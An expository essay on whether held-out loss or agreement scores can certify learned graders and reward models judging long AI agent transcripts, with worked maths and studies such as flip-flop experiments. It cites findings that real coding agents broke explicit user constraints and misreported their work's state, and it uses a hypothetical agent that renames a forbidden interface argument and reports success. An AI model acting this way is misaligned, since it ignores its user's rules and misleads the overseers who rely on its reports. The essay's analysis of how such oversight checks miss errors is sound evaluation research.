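# Whether held-out loss or agreement scores can certify a learned grader's behaviour on long transcripts

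## Learned graders, held-out scores and what it would mean to certify one

A learned grader is a trained model that scores or judges another model's output. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited amount of it, train a grader to imitate it, and use the grader to judge the rest. Before they rely on the grader, they usually check one of two figures. Held-out loss is the grader's average loss on examples kept out of training. Agreement is how often the grader's verdict matches a human label. Both figures are averages, so either can look good while the grader fails on a small but important group of cases.

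Long transcripts of AI agents at work are plausibly one such group. The question is whether held-out loss or an agreement score can certify a grader's behaviour on them. Certifying a grader here means justifying, with stated confidence, an upper limit on its error over a stated class of transcripts.

Whether a learned grader can be certified matters for training, benchmarking and finding faults. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for tuning language models to human preferences, trains a model to raise the grader's score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Benchmark builders use graders to decide which runs count as successes, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge which misclassifies even 10–15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of agents. Engineers also use graders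 to scan agent logs for faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared such scanners with human grades and found that performance varied widely with the underlying model and the kind of fault.

### What there is to read

An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or operate a screen. Its transcript, also called a trajectory, is the full record of the interaction. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines it as all messages joined in chronological order, starting with the initial instructions and then alternating between the model's outputs and the environment's responses.

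Transcript length is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Interlock* (2026) reports a median of about 74,400 tokens over 32,370 completed agent runs, with one run in twenty above 171,500 and a mean of 42 tool calls. Lengths are similar in real use. In *TraceDance* (2026), sessions with the coding agent Claude Code average 52 tool calls and end with about 62,300 tokens of context. The median trial in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) consumes 7.6 million tokens, but this overstates transcript length because most of that is the same context sent again at every model call. People test graders on far shorter material. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the outputs in earlier judge benchmarks typically average under 500 tokens.

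A grader cannot judge a transcript longer than its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, unless somebody shortens the input. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), two graders with 32,000-token windows got about 46% of a long-context test right, but more than 70% of the items that fit in their windows. The usual remedies are to cut the transcript or to let the grader search it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) uses search, giving its judge a small extraction program because the logs run to several megabytes. Both methods select which passages reach the grader, and a passage left out cannot affect the verdict.

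### A number, a verdict, or a mark for every step

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the usual construction, a small extra layer converts a language model's internal state at the last token into a score r. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response the human labeller chose. The underlying theory of preference, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers one response to another at σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

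loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score, even a different constant for each prompt, would leave it unchanged. A low loss is therefore evidence that the grader ranks responses to the same prompt well, but it does not establish a score above which a transcript is acceptable.

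An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict, usually with a written reason. In the simplest setting, it receives a question and two answers, writes a short comparison, and ends with a choice or a tie. Judges of agents often have more information and tools. The judge in *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional office work, can open the agent's files, run code and read the transcript before it returns a yes or no, with reasoning, on each criterion. It is told not to treat claims in the agent's final message about what a file contains as evidence.

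Other graders score each step. A process reward model learns from labels on individual reasoning steps (correct, neutral or incorrect) and scores each step given the prompt and the steps before it. Prompted judges can also score steps. *Counsel* (2026) has a judge assess every model call using only the information the agent had at that moment. On long runs, this kind of grading can exceed a model's input limits. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) sends up to hundreds of screenshots in a single request, and several model families returned errors over payload size, number of images or context window.

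Step scores still have to be combined into one verdict, and that verdict can depend on the rule used to combine them. Suppose a grader marks 119 steps of a 120-step run as correct (1) and one as wrong (0). The mean is 0.992, which looks excellent, but the minimum is 0.

### A rule at step 3, a breach at step 88

In a hypothetical transcript, a coding agent works on a software library for 120 steps. At step 3, the user forbids any change to the public interface, meaning the function names and arguments that other people's programs rely on. At step 88, while fixing a bug, the agent renames an argument of a public function. The edit is tidy, the bug is gone, and the agent reports success in its closing summary.

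The correct verdict is a failure, based on two passages 85 steps apart. This is a long-range dependency, meaning that the correct verdict depends on text far from where the verdict seems to be decided. A grader that reads only the end passes the run. A step-scoring grader that keeps the latest 50 steps in view probably passes it too, because its view at step 88 includes a competent edit but not the rule. A grader with the whole transcript has the necessary information, but it must still connect the two passages.

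Both failures in the example are common in practice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes and misreported the state of its own work in 22.58%. Both failures occurred in 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, or roughly 6% of all episodes. These percentages count only failures that the developer noticed and mentioned, and they don't measure how much later in the transcript the breach came than the rule. A 120-step run is fairly long. The corpus in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) averages about 30 steps on coding and terminal tasks, though its longest runs reach 200.

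The method of Tang and colleagues also shows how easily a grader's input can omit step 88. They sensibly gave a language model each whole session, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3. To keep the input manageable, however, they shortened long agent turns to their beginnings and ends, down to 500 characters per turn in very long sessions. They kept every user message in full, so the rule from step 3 would remain. An edit in the middle of a long agent turn might be cut, leaving the developer's complaint as the only sign of it.

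### How the scores are computed

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grader ranks the better response or transcript higher. Guessing gives 50%. Some judges favour whichever candidate comes first. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired agent transcripts, therefore presents each pair to these judges twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averages the results.

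Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the grader's verdict equals the human label. Part of it comes from luck, and Cohen's kappa is an attempt to remove that part:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the grader and the human gave verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. If both pass half of all transcripts, p_e is 0.5, so a raw agreement of 0.8 gives a kappa of 0.6. The corrected score is hard to interpret when one label is rare, as defects often are, so Tang and colleagues reported plain percent agreement.

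Recall is the share of real defects that the grader reports. It measures something different from agreement. *Catching One in Five* (2026) contrasts whether a judge ranks like a human with what the judge misses. In the library example, the grader fails on recall if it passes the run that broke the rule.

Recall needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a grader that flags every transcript has perfect recall. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault in each copy. Four of the fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals at the same rate because its input was identical for both. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault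 of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. Steps are presumably easier to check in a scripted support desk than in a long coding session, so the perfect result may not carry over. But a judge given only the request and the final reply will fail in any setting where the fault leaves that reply unchanged.

### What an average leaves free

Divide a test set into strata, which are subsets defined in advance, such as all transcripts above 50,000 tokens. For any score that is an average over cases,

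overall score = Σ (share of the test set in the stratum × score in the stratum)

where the sum runs over all strata. Held-out loss, pairwise accuracy and raw agreement all obey this identity. Recall obeys it too, with shares of the defects in place of shares of the cases. Kappa does not, because its chance correction uses totals from the whole set.

If the overall error rate is E and a stratum makes up a share w of the test set, the identity implies that the error rate inside the stratum is at most E/w. This limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the overall error rate is 5% and cases like the library example make up 2% of the test set. Then E/w is 250%, which is no limit at all. The grader could fail every one of those cases and still reach 95% accuracy if it erred on about 3% of the others. The limit falls below 100% only when w exceeds E. If the test set has no long transcripts,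 w = 0 for that stratum, and the overall error rate places no limit on how the grader behaves on them.

The benchmark published by Wang and colleagues has 1,171 pairs in seven splits. The split with the longest transcripts on average, hard planning tasks over several user turns, has 73 pairs, or 6.2% of the total. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 45.8% on that split and 69.0% over all pairs, weighting each split by its size. If it had got all 73 pairs wrong, its overall score would have been 66.1%, and if it had got them all right, the score would have been 72.4%. Performance on the split with the longest transcripts can therefore change the overall score by only about six points.

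Wang and colleagues report an unweighted mean of the seven splits, which gives the 73 pairs in the hard multi-turn split a weight of one seventh. That is defensible for a benchmark about planning, but it hides a large gap between models on that split. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same mean, at 68.5% and 69.0%, yet on the hard multi-turn split GPT-5 scored 45.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.0%. With only 73 pairs, these scores are imprecise. If each pair is treated as one random draw, the 95% interval around GPT-5's score runs from about 35% to 57%, which is compatible with either chance or a modest ability to judge. The transcripts are also short by the standards of current agents, averaging about 6,500 tokens.

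### Three things "certified" might mean

Calling a grader certified may mean only that its average error is low on data like the test set. A held-out average supports that claim directly, provided the test cases are independent random draws from the population the claim refers to and nobody has used them to train or tune the grader. For example, Tang and colleagues had two experts review 200 records chosen at random from those that had passed an automated check. From the experts' verdicts, they estimated that 93% of the records that passed described genuine failures, with a 95% interval from 89% to 96%. The estimate holds for those records taken together, in the proportions in which they occurred. If next year's sessions are longer, those proportions change, and the average can worsen even though the grader is the same.

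A more demanding claim is that error is low in a named stratum, such as transcripts above 50,000 tokens in which the verdict depends on an instruction at least 20,000 tokens back. The general average does not establish this unless the stratum is large enough for the ceiling E/w to be low, which is uncommon. The claim needs random draws from the stratum, and only those count towards the sample size. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, yet the 95% interval still reaches 3.6%. If a held-out set of 10,000 cases contains only 10 long-range ones, the sample size for this claim is 10, and even with no errors on them the same calculation would reach 31%.

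Testers can plan for this by drawing extra cases from rare strata. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* used a stratified random sample and reweighted the results to account for the sampling. The same data can then support claims about both a single stratum and the average, if the sample contains enough of the rare cases and the testers know their true share.

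The strongest claim is that the grader's error is low on every transcript in a class. A single counterexample can refute this claim, but a finite sample cannot establish it unless the sample includes every transcript in the class. Zero errors in a million random draws would still leave the upper limit on the error rate above zero, and any rate above zero means that the grader gets some transcripts in the class wrong. Support for the claim has to come from an argument about how the grader works.

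That argument can be made about some graders, and it counts against them. Suppose the library example has a twin, identical except that the user permits changes to the interface at step 3. The original should fail and the twin should pass. A grader whose input omits step 3 receives the same text for both, so if it always returns the same verdict for the same input, it is wrong about exactly one transcript in every such pair.

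## What held-out loss averages over

If the language model underneath a grader makes poor use of distant text, the grader must pick up that skill during its adaptation to grading or do without it. Developers train these underlying models on next-token loss and usually compare them by it too. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

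Every token has the same weight, 1/n. In a transcript of 74,400 tokens, the median length that *Interlock* reports, a token that depends on a rule from 60,000 tokens earlier counts as much as a closing bracket. How much held-out loss shows about long transcripts therefore depends on how many tokens are easier to predict with distant text, and by how much.

### How little a short memory costs

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, worked out how well a predictor can do while ignoring everything but the recent past. Take any source of sequences, and let I be the mutual information between past and future, meaning the number of nats by which knowledge of the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. Their Proposition 1 concerns the best predictor that has only the latest ℓ tokens. On average, its loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, which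 knows the source and the entire past, by at most

I / ℓ nats per token.

When the short-memory predictor does badly on a token because the right prediction depended on something outside its window, the token itself carries information about that distant thing. Once it appears, the token is inside the window, where it helps with the predictions that follow. The bound holds because the source can produce only I nats of such surprises in total.

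To make this exact, Sharan and colleagues cut the sequence into blocks of ℓ tokens. They first consider a predictor that uses only the earlier tokens in the current block. By the chain rule for mutual information, its excess losses over one block add up to the information that the block carries about the text before it, which is at most I. The real short-memory predictor always uses the previous ℓ tokens, which include everything the first predictor uses, so it does no worse on average. Its excess loss over the block is therefore also at most I, and dividing by ℓ gives the bound.

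With I = 100 nats and ℓ = 1,000, the excess is at most 0.1 nats per token, which raises perplexity by at most about 10%. The formula doesn't include the distance between a token and the text it depends on, so the same bound holds whether the dependencies span 2,000 tokens or two million. Sharan and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. They interpret this partly as a negative result, meaning that average error is a poor measure for training or comparing models when long-range dependencies matter.

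The same calculation applies to the rule against interface changes at step 3 of the library example. The correct verdict on the run depends on the sentence containing that rule, but whether the changes are forbidden or permitted is one yes-or-no fact, worth at most 0.69 nats. If the best possible predictor had the entire transcript except that sentence, its expected extra loss, summed over all later tokens, would be at most 0.69 nats. Averaged over 74,400 tokens, that is less than 0.00001 nats per token, which rounding would hide in any published loss.

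The bound shows that a predictor with a short memory can score well, but it doesn't show that any particular language model is such a predictor. Learning the best short-memory predictor may also take an amount of data that grows exponentially with ℓ. The value of I for agent transcripts is unknown. If it were 10,000 nats, the bound for a window of 1,000 tokens would be 10 nats per token, which is about the loss from guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 22,000 tokens, so the bound would be useless. People have had to measure how much ordinary text depends on distant context.

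### How far back prediction reaches in practice

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. They drew passages from six collections, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, and kept the cases in which a model predicted the token correctly and gave it a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. They then hid all but the last 32 tokens and lengthened the visible text until the model again predicted the right token with a margin of at least 0.2. For sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the model needed at most the last 96 tokens in 75–80% of these cases.

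That figure probably overstates how often a short context is enough. It excludes tokens that the models fail to predict even with the full text, and these may well include the hardest long-range cases. Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much context the models needed to give nearly the same probabilities over all candidate tokens as with the full text. Under their strictest setting, the required lengths varied much more. The texts are also prose of modest length. Agent transcripts repeat file paths and code word for word, so they could need long contexts either more or less often.

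Older work found the same pattern in weaker models. In 2018, Khandelwal and colleagues reported that the perplexity of small recurrent language models stopped improving after about 200 words of context. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues used books from Project Gutenberg to test a transformer that accepted about 8,000 tokens. Its overall perplexity levelled off after about 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 distant tokens did not notably change it.

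Some individual tokens still depended heavily on that distant text. For tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, predictions kept improving as the context grew to the full 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens after the title "Chapter IV". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier title to "Chapter V", the loss on that token rose by more than 10 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000. A 10-nat change in one token's loss changes the average over 8,000 tokens by about 0.001 nats.

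Newer models predict many tokens better when given longer contexts. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three long-context models with between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of preceding text, and perplexity fell steadily as the context grew. In almost all settings, doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens. Some of this must be noise, because each doubling also worsened the prediction of a smaller share of tokens. The result is compatible with that of Vakilian and colleagues, who tested whether the top choice was already right, because a count of improved tokens includes improvements of any size. Held-out loss therefore does respond to distant text, but most of its response could come from slight gains on tokens that were already easy, which reveal little about the few tokens that depend entirely on distant text.

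### Lower loss without better answers

If that is right, two models with the same loss could differ a lot in how well they retrieve distant facts. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found such pairs by training small models on the same data with different attention designs. In a full-attention layer, every token can draw on all the text before it, while in a sliding-window layer it can draw only on the most recent tokens, for example the last 128. Models that mixed the two kinds of layer had almost identical loss curves whatever the window size, but at modest training budgets they differed clearly on a measure of long-context prediction.

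Qiao and colleagues removed the position signal from the full-attention layers of a model with 128-token windows. Validation loss stayed nearly the same, but scores rose on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-context tasks. At 16,000 tokens, the score increased from 35.3 to 44.8 for the version with 0.22 billion parameters and from 46.1 to 52.9 for the version with 0.66 billion. On RULER's retrieval tasks, the larger version improved from 65.9 to 82.3. Validation loss alone would have given almost no basis for choosing between the two designs.

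The comparison is weakened by the models' size, which is tiny by current standards, and by the choice of validation text. The loss was measured on held-out web samples, which the researchers themselves treat as a test of short-context quality, so part of the loss's insensitivity comes from the choice of text. A held-out set of long documents might have distinguished the designs better.

The experiments also suggest that averaging affects what a model learns, as well as what the score shows. Models with a larger window, 2,048 tokens, were slower to develop long-range retrieval in their full-attention layers. Qiao and colleagues argue that once the window supplies most of what a model needs to predict the next token, training gives the full-attention layers little incentive to retrieve anything from farther back.

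A drop in loss can also overstate what a model can do with a long input. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, on long strings of arithmetic problems. Beyond the training length, its perplexity rose above 100. A common remedy is position interpolation, which compresses the position signal so that a longer input fits into the range the model was trained on. With interpolation to 16,384 tokens, perplexity over the second half of the input fell to 15.38. But on the answer tokens it was about 16, worse than the 10 that a uniform guess over the ten digits would give.

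A comparison with the uninterpolated model would suggest a large recovery, although the answers were worse than guesses. A comparison with the model's perplexity inside its training length, about 2.1, would have shown the problem immediately, so the lesson is partly about choosing a baseline. The experiment also doesn't test long-range dependencies, because each problem comes directly before its answer. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to compressing the position signal, which loses precision and makes neighbouring digits harder to tell apart. The same method leaves perplexity roughly unchanged on ordinary prose, which tolerates some loss of precision.

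### A theorem about confident mistakes

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that a mistake can disappear from the average altogether. They studied a copying task, in which the model receives a string of bits followed by a stop mark and must reproduce the string. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design of most current language models, with compact position embeddings, a technical condition that most common position schemes meet.
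- It always outputs the most probable bit, and no probability falls below some fixed floor.
- There is an infinite bit string whose every beginning the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.

Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, the model miscopies some N-bit string on which its average loss is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is fully certain of the original string (γ = 0), its average loss on these miscopied strings tends to zero as N grows.

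The proof builds on a 2025 continuity result by Pasten and colleagues. When two inputs have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, such a transformer gives nearly the same output probabilities for both. When N is large, flipping one bit in the string that the model copies well changes such a small fraction of the input that the model still reproduces the original string, which is now wrong in one place. The floor on probabilities limits how much that error adds to the loss. With a floor of one in a million, it adds at most 13.8 nats to the total, or 0.00014 nats per bit when averaged over 100,000 bits.

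Veličković and colleagues checked the effect on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the second one correctly fell sharply, while the losses on the two strings moved together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes stopped early.

This existence theorem guarantees at least one bad input at every large enough length, but it doesn't estimate how common such inputs are. The length at which the guarantee begins depends on the model and could be longer than any transcript a grader will be given. The condition about an infinite string is also a strong assumption. The theorem does show that the loss on a single long output, however low, cannot establish that the output is correct.

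### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

There is a constructive answer to all this, which is to keep the loss and change the tokens that go into it. Sharan and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that testers might score a predictor only at chosen points. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, turned that idea into a usable measure, LongPPL. A separate evaluator model first computes how much the distant text helps with each token x:

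gain(x) = log P(x | all preceding text) − log P(x | last K tokens)

where K is small, for example 64. LongPPL keeps a token only if

gain(x) > α and log P(x | all preceding text) > β

for two fixed thresholds α and β, and it is the perplexity of the tested model on the tokens that remain. The condition on β removes tokens that the evaluator predicts badly even with everything in view, since those are hard for reasons unrelated to distance.

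Fang and colleagues first checked the rule on a retrieval benchmark, where they knew which tokens contained the answer. The two quantities together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2, meaning that distant text made them more than seven times as probable. Across various models, LongPPL on those reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, so models with lower LongPPL tended to score higher. Ordinary perplexity on the same reports had almost no correlation with LongBench scores.

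This is good evidence that the averaging causes much of the trouble. Veličković and colleagues agree that LongPPL need not suffer from the dilution in their theorem, because it averages over far fewer tokens. Still, a lower ordinary loss does tend to come with better use of distant text when the design stays fixed and attention is exact. In the controlled comparison by Qiao and colleagues, loss and LongPPL both fell smoothly as the researchers added parameters and training data to models with full attention throughout. Loss is a poor guide when the designs differ, or when somebody has modified a model to accept inputs longer than those it trained on.

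LongPPL is reliable only where long contexts matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied it to short reasoning chains, where two versions reached rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82. A more serious limit for certification is that LongPPL measures only how well a model handles dependencies that the evaluator already handles. If the evaluator fails to connect a breach at step 88 with a rule at step 3, the affected tokens show no gain and drop out of the test. A correlation of −0.96 across models describes their ranking but doesn't give any model's error rate.

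### From tokens to pairs

A reward model's held-out loss averages over pairs of responses rather than tokens. A pair of 74,400-token transcripts contributes one term, the same as a pair of 500-token answers, so thousands of easy tokens can't dilute a mistake on the long pair.

The short-memory bound doesn't carry over either, because it relied on the predictor making up for what it missed in later predictions, and a grader gives only one verdict. Suppose that two runs in the library example fix the same bug, one by renaming the argument and the other by a clumsier route that leaves the interface alone. If the user forbids interface changes, the clumsier run is better; if the user permits them, suppose the rename is better. A grader whose input omits step 3 gives the same difference in scores, m, in both cases, so m has the wrong sign in one of them. The average of −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m)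 is never below 0.693, the loss of a pure guess, so this grader could not do better than guessing on a test set split evenly between the two kinds of case, whatever it had learned. By contrast, the next-token loss for the same missing sentence was below 0.00001 nats per token.

So preference loss is capable of exposing long-range failures, provided that the held-out set contains enough of them. Usually it contains few. Suppose that 95% of the pairs are short, with an average loss of 0.20, and 5% are long, with the grader giving both transcripts equal scores. The overall loss is

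0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.693 = 0.225

Nothing about 0.225 points to a grader that has learned nothing about long transcripts. Very different graders produce the same figure:

| Grader | Loss on short pairs (95%) | Loss on long pairs (5%) | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on short pairs, guesses on long ones | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0.225 |
| Equally good on both | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Slightly weaker on short pairs, strong on long ones | 0.230 | 0.130 | 0.225 |

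A developer who wanted a lower overall loss would also have little reason to work on the long pairs. Reducing the guessing grader's loss on long pairs to 0.20 would lower the overall loss by 0.025. Reducing the loss on short pairs from 0.20 to 0.174 would lower it by the same amount, and data for short pairs are much cheaper to collect.

Preference loss is more sensitive to confident errors than to guesses. If the grader scored the worse transcript 2 points higher in every long pair, the loss on those pairs would be 2.13 and the overall loss 0.296, which somebody might notice. But the logarithm that produces this sensitivity can also make selection by loss favour a less accurate grader. Veličković and colleagues analysed a classifier that chooses between two options, always with the same confidence. Its loss is exactly the preference loss of a reward model whose score differences all have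 the same size. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, always with 99% confidence, has a loss of 0.93, while one that ranks 70% correctly, always with 70% confidence, has a loss of 0.61.

This kind of reversal is more likely when the test inputs are longer than the training inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd number of ones, and compared checkpoints saved during training. On new strings of the trained lengths, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. This is a toy task, but a reward model trained on short answers and tested on agent transcripts faces a similar change in length. A rise in loss on long pairs may mean more errors or only more confidence, so testers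 also need to measure accuracy.

It is an open question whether the theorem about copying has a counterpart for reward models. The averaging half of the proof does not apply, because each pair contributes only one term to the loss. The continuity half might apply. If changing "forbid" to "permit" among 74,400 tokens barely changes the reward model's internal state at the last token, it also barely changes the score. Attention dilution, the thinning of attention as the input grows, would also make the score less sensitive to that change.

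When the grader is an LLM judge, held-out loss can again be an average over tokens. If a developer uses ordinary next-token loss to fine-tune a judge to write a reason and then a verdict, the loss mostly measures how predictable the wording of the reason is, because the verdict may be only one token in 300. If the other 299 tokens have a loss of 0.5 nats each, the average is 0.501 when the verdict is no better than a coin toss and 0.498 when it is perfect.

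For reward models, splitting the held-out loss by length is an easy improvement. In the worked case, it would show a loss of 0.20 on short pairs and 0.693 on long ones. But a long transcript doesn't always involve a long-range dependency. The success of many long runs depends on something in their last few hundred tokens. If only one long pair in ten depended on distant text, and the grader guessed on those and had a loss of 0.20 on the others, its loss on long pairs would be 0.249, not far above its loss on short ones. Controlled tasks such as flip-flop experiments, in which a model must recall a bit set earlier in the sequence, avoid this problem because the experimenter fixes the distance in advance.

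## A controlled experiment in which high held-out accuracy conceals long-range errors

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small transformers on the flip-flop task. Almost all of them answered every held-out question correctly, but most made errors on a kind of string that was rare in training.

A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the bit that follows it, and i (ignore) precedes a random bit with no effect. After r (read), the next bit must equal the one most recently written. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read. For example,

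w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

is valid, because the only write stored a 0. The string

w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0

is invalid, because the second write replaced the 0 with a 1, so the read should return 1.

The model has to predict the bit after each read. The other bits are random, so Liu and colleagues left them out of the score. Every scored token depends on an earlier write, so the score isn't diluted the way ordinary next-token loss is. Guessing gets half of the reads right.

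### Perfect on held-out strings, wrong on rare ones

Each string had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions with their bits. The models trained on strings with 80% ignores, and Liu and colleagues then tested them on three sets:

| Test set | Ignores | Writes | Reads | Strings | Reads scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 1% | 1% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
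| Dense | 10% | 45% | 45% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

Sparse strings have long gaps between a write and the read that depends on it, while dense strings have many writes close together. Both can occur in the training data but almost never do.

The main model was a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They also trained at least 25 copies of each variant.

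The final held-out error was exactly zero, except in a few runs that had not finished learning. The same models made scattered errors on the sparse and dense sets. Their error rate on those sets differed widely between seeds, and it rose and fell between checkpoints of a single run while the held-out error stayed flat. A test of one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the next one, even when the training recipe is unchanged.

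A later replication shows how much a perfect held-out score can hide. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, trained nine transformer designs on the task, with four seeds each. The designs differed mainly in how attention handles position and irrelevant text. All nine scored 100% on held-out strings. Five of them show the range on the rare ones, where the score is the share of strings answered without any error:

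| Design | Held-out | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions (RoPE) | 100% | 72.8% | 100% |
| Learned bias for relative distance | 100% | 70.5% | 41.2% |
| Learned absolute positions | 100% | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| No position signal | 100% | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The design without a position signal was almost perfect on sparse strings but got only 0.15% of dense strings right. That score makes individual reads seem less accurate than they are, because a dense string contains about 115 reads and a single error fails the whole string. If errors were independent, an error rate of 5–6% per read would be enough to produce it. Even so, held-out accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these designs to another.

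The rare strings are a fair test. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can represent the correct solution. They also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and trained for a twentieth as many steps as the transformers. It made no errors on either rare set in any of 100 runs. The training data were therefore sufficient for the LSTM to learn the general rule, while the transformers, with the same held-out score, usually learned something that matched the rule only on common strings.

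### Why the held-out set could not show it

The calculation here is an illustration, not a result from the paper. At a given read, the last write lies more than 50 instructions back if none of the previous 50 instructions was a write. When writes make up a share p of all instructions, this has probability (1 − p)^50. Suppose that a model gets half of the reads beyond a certain distance wrong and all others right:

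| | Held-out (10% writes) | Sparse (1% writes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads with the last write over 50 instructions back | 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5% | 0.99^50 ≈ 61% |
| Overall error if half of those are wrong | 0.26% | 30% |
| Reads with the last write over 100 instructions back | 0.9^100 ≈ 0.003% | 0.99^100 ≈ 37% |
| Overall error if half of those are wrong | 0.001% | 18% |

The true shares are somewhat lower, because a read near the start of a string can't be that far from a write.

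A model that fails on reads with gaps longer than 50 instructions would get 99.74% of held-out reads right, which most testers would accept. But it would make about 70 errors on 26,508 reads, and Liu and colleagues mostly saw none. A model that fails only on gaps longer than 100 instructions fits their result better. The held-out set contains, on average, fewer than one such read, so this model would usually get a perfect score on it while failing on more than a tenth of the sparse reads.

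The held-out set should contain somewhat more than 100 reads with a gap above 50. A perfect score therefore puts the upper end of a 95% interval for the error rate on such reads at about 3%, provided they come from strings with the usual mix of instructions. The set provides practically no evidence about gaps above 100, so it gives no useful limit on the error rate there. Collecting 100 reads with gaps above 100 from ordinary strings would take a held-out set about 230 times as large, whereas about 110 sparse strings would supply them on average.

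Distance doesn't explain the errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually only one or two instructions back. These strings contain about 115 writes, compared with about 26 in a typical training string. A tester who divided the test set only by distance would have missed these failures. Sorting transcripts only by length could likewise miss a grader's errors if they came from the number of times the user had changed an instruction.

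### What reduced the errors

Training on the rare cases reduced errors far more than any other change Liu and colleagues tried. When they trained the main model on an equal mix of ordinary, sparse and dense strings, 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors on any of the three sets. They describe this in their conclusion as working perfectly, which overstates the result because the other 19 runs still made errors. The remedy also requires knowing in advance which rare cases matter, which is easy when two percentages define them but much harder for agent transcripts.

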